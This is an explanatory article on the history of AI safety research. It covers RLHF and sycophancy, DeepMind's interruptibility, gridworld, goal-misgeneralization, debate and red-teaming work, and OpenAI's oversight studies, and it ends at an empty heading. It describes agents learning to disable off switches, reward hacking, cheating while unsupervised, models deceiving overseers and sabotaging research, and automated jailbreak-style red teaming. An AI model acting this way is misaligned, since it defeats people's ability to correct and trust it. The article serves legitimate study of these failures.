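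Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said one round of training on human-written text would not have been enough, because a model struggles to match text it may not be able to produce. He said several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers each time, could have come "pretty close", but that this would have been "non-trivial". This method doesn't use a reward model, but it still depends on repeated human feedback.

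He also said that training on conversations gave the model a more coherent personality, independently of reinforcement learning. Labellers found it confusing to judge whether a model had completed a piece of text helpfully, but they already had an idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models in the API were "fundamentally the same technology", with RLHF "maybe" a small difference.

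A small technical difference can still matter commercially, because one very bad answer can embarrass a company more than many good ones help it. One commenter guessed that RLHF is about as good as imitation at producing good answers but better at preventing bad ones. The critic's example was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and the critic called the result "economically unviable".

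Christiano replied that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, and neither had used RLHF. One poorly made product, whose training outsiders could only guess at, is weak evidence of how well imitation could work at its best. Still, the tests on ordinary requests don't resolve the concern about rare, terrible replies.

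### Would another team have done it?

Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, as Manke reported for UC Berkeley. Christiano argued that this team would have used RLHF, or something equally good, without any push from the safety researchers. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things, and InstructGPT used a learning algorithm that he and colleagues had published in 2017. Schulman told Patel that he and his team turned to language models after GPT-3, and that they came to chat through WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web, because people wanted to ask it follow-up questions.

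The critic was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted that. In any case, Schulman's team did not work independently of the earlier safety work. He co-authored the InstructGPT paper, and his team mixed the instruction-following data with its own chat data. Nobody can observe what the team would have built without that earlier work.

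Google is a more independent example. It had already published two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, so the idea of a conversational model did not depend on OpenAI's safety team. But according to Schulman, these were mostly for fun, with the model playing a character, and weren't much use for tasks like fixing code. The evidence suggests that without the early work on RLHF, someone would still have built a useful chatbot, but months or possibly a year or so later. This estimate is based on a few insiders' recollections and one good experiment, so it could easily be wrong.

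If that is right, the benefits of RLHF also came only somewhat earlier. Christiano accepted this and said the value was in starting the harder follow-up research sooner. But he conceded that most of that research didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on a smaller version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to the companies and spent the time on ideas that worked with small models. He called this the most compelling argument against his work's impact, and it seems more damaging than the $10 billion.

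### What human feedback does not fix

Christiano wanted people to ask whether each RLHF project addressed an important failure, and to reject the "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He never claimed that every improvement to RLHF was good for safety. He was keen on work that would get correct answers from models when people can't easily check those answers, and on cases where a model seems to contain information that it doesn't give its users.

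*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough account of the method's failures from these years. It separates problems that better practice could solve from those that would require replacing the method or adding other safety measures. It puts careless labelling in the first group, since a company can pay for more time and better checks.

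One problem with human feedback is that people miss errors. In a study of model-written summaries cited by Casper and colleagues, evaluators overlooked more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A reward model trained on such judgements learns to reward mistakes that people don't notice. In another experiment, people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

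Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose labellers always rate answer A at 1. Answer B is worth 10, but they recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it at 0. Their average rating for B is 4, yet they choose A in 60% of comparisons. Under the standard formula, the reward model learns to score A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training then favours the worse answer.

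Something similar happens when labellers disagree, as OpenAI's often did. The usual method treats the disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference prevails. Careful recruitment helps, but a single score can't represent two groups who want opposite things.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the flaw that follows most directly from training on approval. Ethan Perez and colleagues measured it in 2022 and found that it can worsen as models get larger. It also appeared in models trained without RLHF, perhaps because larger models are better at predicting what a person believes. RLHF did not remove sycophancy and in some cases amplified it, but Casper and colleagues thought the extent to which RLHF causes the problem was unclear. Choosing less biased labellers may help, but as long as the reward measures approval, a model can earn it by flattering people or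 by sounding confident when it is wrong.

RLHF had other limits in 2023. Models trained with it still made things up, leaked private information and let users get around their restrictions. OpenAI found that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right.

Some critics worry that RLHF hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving whatever looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately use weak overseers and have stronger ones check the results, which makes it easier to study how a model misleads people. He also thought companies without RLHF would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes.

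The more basic disagreement is about whether training on human judgements can be extended to systems much more capable than people. Christiano acknowledged that if it can't, most of the benefits he claimed aren't real. He thought most of the arguments for failure apply only somewhere beyond human ability, and nobody knows how far beyond. He also thought the existing arguments might justify a 50% probability, but not 90%, that models would learn to deceive their overseers despite simple precautions.

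## Which other DeepMind safety results shaped the field?

DeepMind's safety researchers also worked on problems that human feedback left open, such as how to switch off a system that gets more reward by staying on. The ideas and vocabulary they published between 2016 and 2023 have lasted well, but fewer people seem to have used their test software and mathematics. Citation counts don't show this difference, because a researcher can cite a paper to acknowledge a problem without using anything in it.

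### Off switches and small worlds

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) addressed how people could interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote it with Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" uses the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. The outdoor job matters more, so the robot should prefer it. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Half its trips now earn nothing, so the average reward for carrying falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Because shutdowns reduce its reward, a robot that could reach its off switch might also learn to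 disable it.

Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of a feature of the world. An agent is safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. This depends on how the agent learns. Many algorithms keep an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from taking each action in each situation. After every step, an algorithm called Q-learning moves its estimate towards

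r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in the next situation)

where r is the reward it just received and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Another algorithm, Sarsa, moves its estimate towards

r + γ × (the Q of the action it actually takes next).

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. If an operator forces a robot to stop, unmodified Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate of the robot's previous action, so that action looks worse. Q-learning considers only the best action available next, so the forced stop doesn't count against the previous action.

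The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the button can't work every time during learning. Its reliability can only rise towards 100% as training goes on. This limits its value as an emergency stop, because it can fail early in training, when the agent is clumsiest.

The paper got a lot of press, which was "often hyperbolic" according to *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2016). In *New paper*, MIRI (2016) more soberly called the paper a new angle on corrigibility, the problem of building agents that help their operators correct or replace them.

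The next year DeepMind turned this and seven other problems into small computer games. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used grids of at most ten by ten cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent sees a reward function, but a second, hidden function measures what the designers really want. The game tests a specification problem if the two functions differ, and robustness if they are the same, meaning whether the agent can still get its reward in difficult conditions.

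In the off-switch game, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and each episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent there until the episode ends. A longer route passes over a button that disables the freezing. Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the route over the button takes 11.

- On the direct route, the agent scores 50 − 7 = 43 if it gets through and −100 if it freezes, which averages −28.5.
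- On the route over the button, it scores 50 − 11 = 39 every time.

An agent that maximizes only its reward will press the button. The hidden function counts only episodes without an interruption, so it scores the direct route 43 and the button route 39. By that measure, the agent should take the direct route even though it may be interrupted.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the game. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as expected from the theory. It did so only after the researchers changed their code so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it, not the one it had chosen.

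The same indifference that makes Q-learning safe around an off switch caused a failure in another game. On its way to gold worth 50 points, the agent can drink whisky worth 5 points, after which 90% of its moves are random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated the value of drinking as if it would walk straight to the gold afterwards. A version that used Sarsa's rule instead learned to avoid the whisky.

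Both algorithms also cheated in other games. In one, they put a bucket over the agent's head so that all the tomato plants looked watered. In another, they took a forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. The agent never sees the function that judges it, so one could call the tests unfair. Leike and colleagues agreed that the failures were predictable, but replied that real designers also leave things out of their reward functions. They added that an agent can earn more reward by fixing a robustness problem, but has no reason to fix a faulty reward function. This is a good argument for working on specification first, but it also means that the games are better for explaining the problem than for ranking algorithms.

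Researchers outside DeepMind used the games. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) reports an experiment on the game in which a robot must cross an island without touching the water. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still listed the games among the field's benchmarks. They are probably used less now, because attention moved to language models and researchers can learn little about those from a ten-by-ten grid. But researchers still study whether a system behaves differently when nobody is watching. In 2025, Dragan and colleagues described extensive research at Google DeepMind on systems that might deliberately get around safety measures.

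Victoria Krakovna, who helped design the games, also kept a public list of specification gaming cases. Orseau and Armstrong mention a typical case, in which a program learned to pause Tetris forever so that it could never lose. A long list of such cases is harder to dismiss than a single one, which can sound like a funny bug. The list needed no theory, and its vocabulary is still in use. Dragan and colleagues present specification gaming as one of two ways a system can end up pursuing the wrong goal.

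### Finding a bad incentive on paper

Most known cases of specification gaming were found after the system had been trained. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and their colleagues wanted to spot bad incentives before training by drawing a diagram. Their paper *Agent Incentives* (2021) used the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for every click.

A causal influence diagram of the system uses arrows to connect its decision about which posts to show, the user's opinions, and the user's clicks. One arrow runs from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from posts to opinions, because reading changes people's minds, and a third runs from opinions to clicks. The system can have an incentive to control something only if you can follow the arrows from its decision, through that thing, to its reward.

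The path from posts to opinions to clicks satisfies the rule, so the system may gain by changing what the user believes. For example, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, the system may do better by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The opinions the user held before reading the posts also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions, so the system can't control them. The group's first version, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), still counted such things as incentives, a mistake that *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) corrected.

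Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for predicted clicks, using a separate model of what the user originally liked. Changes in the user's opinions don't affect this reward, so the system has no incentive to cause them. The predictions have to be about the user as they were before reading the posts, or that incentive returns. The company also has to accept a system that doesn't pursue actual clicks, which may be the harder requirement to meet.

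The same approach works for fairness. Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades using data in which race affects which school people attended, and school affects grades. The best predictor will use applicants' schools, and so treat them differently by race even if it never sees their race. Taking school out of the data removes the incentive.

The theorems are exact only about the diagram. Applying them to a real system requires knowing which arrows to draw, and the diagram doesn't show whether an incentive is strong or weak. *Agent Incentives* also covers only a single decision. It lists several applications to AI safety, including work on interruption and reward tampering, but many of these share authors with the original papers. The method has an open-source software package and some outside users, but it seems to have remained a specialist tool.

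### Right reward, wrong goal

Causal influence diagrams describe what the best possible agent would do, but a trained network may behave differently even if the reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which a system learned an unintended goal that happened to earn full reward in training.

In one experiment, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in an order it had to discover. During training, a second player that knew the order often went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then replaced that player with one that always went in the wrong order. The agent kept following and incurring penalties, although it could see its own rewards, and did much worse than an agent that moved at random.

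The agent was still skilled enough to get around every obstacle on the way to the wrong spheres. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map. They called that a failure of capability, which is usually less harmful because a stuck agent scores about zero, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do real damage.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where a system could do the intended task in a new situation, perhaps with a little extra tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition is broad enough to include language models because it doesn't require the system to want anything or to represent a goal internally. The researchers showed Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked sums, each with exactly two unknown values that it had to ask about. When they asked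 it to work out 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?"

More varied training often helps. In another game, an agent collected apples for points and shields for protection against monsters. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this, but the researchers knew which difference between training and testing mattered. By contrast, nobody training a scheduling assistant in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic, so it might have kept booking restaurants during one.

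The diagnosis is harder outside such games. OpenAI's InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues suggested that it had learned to be informative even when the answer was harmful. But its labellers had put helpfulness first and may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. One InstructGPT researcher guessed that the labellers had disagreed. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the training data.

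Shah and colleagues built many of their cases to show the problem, so these are weak evidence of how common it is. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already demonstrated the problem by training an agent to collect a coin at the end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the end of the level instead. DeepMind's main contributions were a definition that went beyond reinforcement learning and a wider range of examples.

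Other researchers have used goal misgeneralization in their own arguments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses it to argue that some ordinary improvements could backfire, because a system that plans better will pursue a wrong goal more competently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names it as one of two general ways in which training to maximise reward can produce misaligned systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026), by contrast, quotes the definition from Langosco's group and cites Shah and colleagues as companion evidence. Of the DeepMind safety concepts from these years, researchers in 2025 and 2026 seem to use goal misgeneralization and specification gaming most.

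### Judging harder work

In 2017, DeepMind and OpenAI together trained AI systems using human judgements, a method that works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling to extend the method to tasks that people can't judge unaided.

Suppose you want to train an AI system to write a fantasy novel. Someone would have to read every draft to say which was better, and that would take far too long. So you first train simpler assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, since people can judge each of these jobs directly. With the assistants' help, a person can then compare novels and train the novel-writing system. That system might in turn help people judge something harder.

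The proposal assumes that a model can learn accurately enough what users intend, and that judging a result is easier than producing it, at least for many tasks that matter. For example, in mathematics, it can be extremely hard to find a round trip on a large road network that visits every town exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it.

Each step also adds risk. If no assistant checks whether the plot makes sense, the author can neglect it without being penalized. An assistant's mistakes go into the training of the next system, and Leike and colleagues didn't know whether those mistakes would grow or shrink from one system to the next. They thought the greatest weakness might be agents that exploit the reward model. In an Atari experiment they described, an agent trained against a fixed reward model kept raising its predicted score while its real score collapsed.

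The paper does not test the recursive method, and it states that the method is not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. It influenced what people worked on next. Leike continued with the problem at OpenAI after 2021, and in 2025 Dragan and colleagues described a similar approach called amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other systems' answers. DeepMind shares the credit with OpenAI, where researchers proposed two related methods in the year the paper came out.

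DeepMind later tested whether a trainer should check only a model's final answer or every step of its reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. The model learned either from final answers alone or by imitating full solutions that people had written.

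For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers then either took the most common answer or used a reward model to help choose. They trained some reward models to predict whether the final answer would be right, and another on solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake. They counted both wrong answers and solutions that reached the right answer but contained at least one wrong step.

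| How the model learned | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
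| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Training on final answers gave almost as many correct answers as training on human solutions, but the reasoning behind them was much worse. This matters for pupils learning from the solutions, and for safety, because a correct answer can hide a bad method. The best earlier systems got 16.8% of final answers wrong. The best new model had an error rate of 2.7% when it could skip the 30% of problems where its confidence was lowest.

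The figures for wrong steps are rough because they come from only 200 problems per model. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to spot the mistake and 31.7% if one was enough, so the gap between 3.4% and 4.4% means very little. Surprisingly, the reward model trained on final answers agreed better with people's marks for individual steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. This may be peculiar to simple arithmetic, as Uesato and colleagues warned.

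OpenAI's "Let's Verify Step by Step" made the same comparison in 2023. But developers later trained systems on computer-checked answers, which is closer to the method that gave the worst reasoning in DeepMind's study, so the recommendation had less lasting influence than the question. Google DeepMind still works on the underlying concern, and in 2025 Dragan and colleagues described a training method meant to keep a system's long-term plans understandable to people.

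### Rules and attacks

Geoffrey Irving, who later led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, co-wrote the maths study and two chatbot studies from the same year. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind never released. Sparrow added 23 written rules and web search to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

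The rules were short and specific, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". The researchers based them partly on a 2021 survey of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, from which they took possible harms involving discrimination, exclusion, toxicity, misinformation and the way people relate to chatbots. They found other harms in the wider literature. They started from published risks because their untrained chatbot rarely said anything harmful unless provoked, which left few bad examples to learn from. The survey directly changed how DeepMind trained Sparrow, though Weidinger worked on both.

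Human raters chose the best of several replies. They were also given a single rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and said whether it had. The researchers trained the usual reward models for people's preferences and another to predict whether a reply broke a given rule, then trained Sparrow to do well on both. Asking about one rule at a time gives more useful information than asking whether a conversation was "harmful", because developers can see what went wrong.

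Under these attacks, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of conversations. Because participants were trying to make it fail, this rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, and determined attackers with more time might have succeeded more often. When Sparrow answered a factual question and showed its evidence, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. But a plausible answer can still be false if the web page it came from is wrong.

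The rules also applied only to single replies, so they did not cover harms that appear only across many. Glaese and colleagues found that their training could make certain biases worse even as Sparrow got better at following its rules. They also said the list of rules was incomplete and needed much more work before real use. Written rules later became a common way to guide chatbots, but Google and Anthropic were working on similar ideas at the time, so it is hard to say how much of this came from Sparrow.

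Human raters are expensive and can think of only so many attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) therefore used one language model to write questions designed to provoke offensive replies from another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier trained to detect offensive text checked the replies and flagged tens of thousands. The methods for writing questions ranged from asking the model for some to training it with reinforcement learning.

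Anthropic went further with human attackers the same year. It published the 38,961 attacks they wrote for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) so that others could study them. By 2024, red-teaming was standard enough for *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) to call it an essential tool. Researchers also developed more elaborate automated methods, such as the one in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

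An automated search is only as good as the program that checks the replies. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), human volunteers failed to get a single reply that the checker rated more likely toxic than not, while the automated attacker got many. But one of those replies, which the checker gave a 98.7% probability of being toxic, told a user that cats aren't sentient and so can't be friends with people. That is mistaken and a little rude, but hardly dangerous. Some of the failures that automated red-teaming finds may therefore be the checker's mistakes, so a count of them means little until someone has read a sample.

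### From tests to safety frameworks

Toby Shevlane and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere addressed risks such as a model helping someone attack a power grid in "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023). They proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, separately, whether it is inclined to use them to cause harm. Developers would then use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model and how closely to guard it.

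Google DeepMind later adopted the Frontier Safety Framework, a policy with much the same logic. Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the company regularly tests its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and that the framework sets out how it tests them and what protections it applies, including for cybersecurity and biological risks. The company also studies which levels of capability call for stronger security.

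This looks like the clearest case of a proposal from DeepMind's safety and policy staff becoming part of how the company handles its strongest models. The paper gave people inside and outside the company a common description of what to test for, though it may not have caused the framework, since other developers were moving towards similar rules. Both the paper and the framework cover what a model might do on its own as well as what people might do with it. Two outside research groups, Apollo and Redwood Research, advised on the misalignment section of the framework's 2025 version.

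## What else did OpenAI's safety researchers produce?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had six authors, but only John Schulman worked at OpenAI at the time. Three of the others were at Google Brain, one was at Stanford and one was at UC Berkeley. The paper still shaped OpenAI's safety research because Amodei, Christiano and Olah later worked there.

The paper is about accidents, and its running example is an office-cleaning robot that could go wrong in five ways:

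- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and nobody has time to check every decision.
- Unsafe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
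- Distributional shift: it learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous in a factory.

Until then, much of the public argument about AI accidents had concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents more productively without such extreme cases. They described each problem in the ordinary terms of machine learning and suggested experiments, some of them very small, so even researchers who dismissed the idea of superintelligence could work on the problems. One experiment was to teach a program to balance a pole while showing it its reward in only 10% of attempts, and see whether it learned nearly as fast as usual.

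Later work continued to use the list. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and uses its five problems as headings, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces AI safety with the paper's example of a cleaning robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) is more critical. It matches three of the five problems to real cases and looks for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks don't adequately address. These later papers are good evidence that the original changed how people talk about safety, but much weaker evidence that anyone has solved the problems.

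### Splitting a question into pieces

OpenAI's safety researchers did most of their best-known work on scalable oversight, for tasks that no one person can judge, such as designing a city's transit system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called iterated amplification, in which a person gets help from the model they are training:

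1. The person takes a hard question, thinks of smaller questions that would help, and gives these to copies of the model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the hard question.
3. The model learns to give that final answer directly.
4. The improved model then helps the person with harder questions, and the process repeats.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can work out alone. After that it can answer the easy parts of slightly harder questions. One of the test tasks was to follow an item through up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. You can split 64 shuffles into two sets of 32, each of those into two sets of 16, and so on. A model that can follow one shuffle can help produce correct answers for two, then four, and after six doublings, 64.

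On five toy tasks of this kind, the method worked almost as well as training on the correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training and about twice the computation per question. It used tens of thousands of examples from the "expert" of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for the standard approach. But the expert was a short program with the method for splitting each task built in. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments therefore did not test whether people can split up interesting real problems, an ability the whole proposal depends on.

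### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping people judge an AI system's answers by having a second system argue against it. The two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

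Suppose you ask where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so you lean towards Bob. Alice points out that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which you hadn't thought of, and now Alaska looks better. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she gives up and Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best choice. Each side goes straight to the point it thinks will decide the matter, so you never hear about the beaches or the average temperatures.

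This is why a short debate could in theory settle a very large question. Suppose Alice says there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks how many of them are in the lower half. She says 95, which is true, so she must be claiming 75 in the upper half, where there are only 73. Bob picks the upper half, Alice has to split her count again, and at least one of the two new counts must be wrong. After about ten splits they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

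Irving and colleagues put this in the language of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Let H be a judge that can do only quick checks. A single system that offers evidence x for an answer to the question q can convince H if

there is an x such that H(q, x) says yes.

In a debate with one reply, the first system can win only if

there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) says yes.

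Each extra round of debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question, so the same judge can settle harder questions. With perfect players and enough rounds, debate can solve every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go if the game's length is limited. The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the final check, but human judges do make mistakes.

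The main experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs had access to the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, received only the four or six pixels they revealed. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest side wins if the liar must commit to a claim |
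|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit at the start accounts for much of the gain. The test was fairly strict, because the liar got to try all nine wrong digits on each image and won if any of them fooled the judge. But the judge had none of a person's prejudices or limits of attention, and the debates involved no verbal arguments. Irving and colleagues thought language models were still too poor for those in 2018. They also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and in informal games the honest player usually won.

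They worried most that people might believe what they wanted to hear. That worry is still current. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using debates in which a language model wrote statements from a fixed plan of evidence and conclusions, while a separate plan controlled only the style.

The theory of debate has also developed. The original version could require the honest side to do an impossibly long calculation, and it didn't cover AI systems that behave partly at random. By November 2023 Irving was at Google DeepMind, where Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules that fixed both problems, at least in theory (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023). The same three published another version in 2025, meant to stop a debater from hiding a flaw in a complicated argument, and *Debate is efficient with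 your time* (2026) continues the theoretical work.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on debate. Its example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The system would have to be good at debating, this skill would have to make it mostly honest, it would have to stay honest in use, and the job would have to tolerate a few errors. Seven years after the first paper on debate, the safety case was still a sketch with open problems.

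### Whole novels and hidden flaws

OpenAI first tried splitting a large language task into smaller ones by training a model to summarise novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut each book into sections and trained GPT-3 to summarise a section. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. People judged each summary only against the section or summaries it was based on, so they could give feedback without reading the book. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

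For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

Some of the mistakes came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Similarly, a clue in a detective story looks too minor to keep until the ending shows why it mattered. Mistakes also built up from one level to the next, and training on the upper levels did not improve the results. The method worked on a real task, but it had trouble with details that mattered only in the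 context of the whole book. That is worrying if you hope to use it to spot a subtle plan in a long piece of work.

The next year OpenAI tested whether a model could help people find mistakes. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. In one example, the model criticised a summary for placing a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. Labellers who saw eight of the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those working alone.

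To check whether the extra criticisms were any good, the researchers also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The people who had written those summaries judged 71% of the labellers' criticisms valid when the labellers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were not mostly invalid. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though, and the model's criticisms were less helpful than people's.

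Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was bad with how well it could explain why. Models were worse at explaining, and there was no clear sign that the gap shrank as they got larger. This matters because a model that detects a flaw but can't describe it gives little help to the person relying on its critiques.

### Checking every step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) examined whether to judge a model's final answer or each step of its reasoning. DeepMind had studied the same question on primary-school maths. The OpenAI study used harder, competition-style problems, a stronger model (GPT-4 before any human-feedback training) and much more feedback. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or unclear.

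A reward model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct. It scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities together. A solution with three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score about 0.41, so one doubtful step was enough to give the whole solution a low score. GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one with the highest score. The system solved 78.2% of 500 problems.

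Choosing solutions by judging each step gave the right answer to 72.9% of 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, which the model could not have seen before. Choosing with a reward model trained on final answers gave 63.8%, and taking the most common answer gave 61.3%. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions. Judging steps did better again, although a large reward model replaced the human labellers in that comparison.

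The researchers released all the labels, and others have since looked for ways to produce such labels without human labellers. One method completes a solution many times from a given step and checks how often the answer is right. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and uses them to train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language.

Some papers also question the approach. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that reward models of this kind often fail on problems harder than those in the standard test sets, and do worse there than models that write criticisms. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that because the judge of steps is itself learned, a model can still game it and people still can't see how it decides.

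### Weak teachers and strong students

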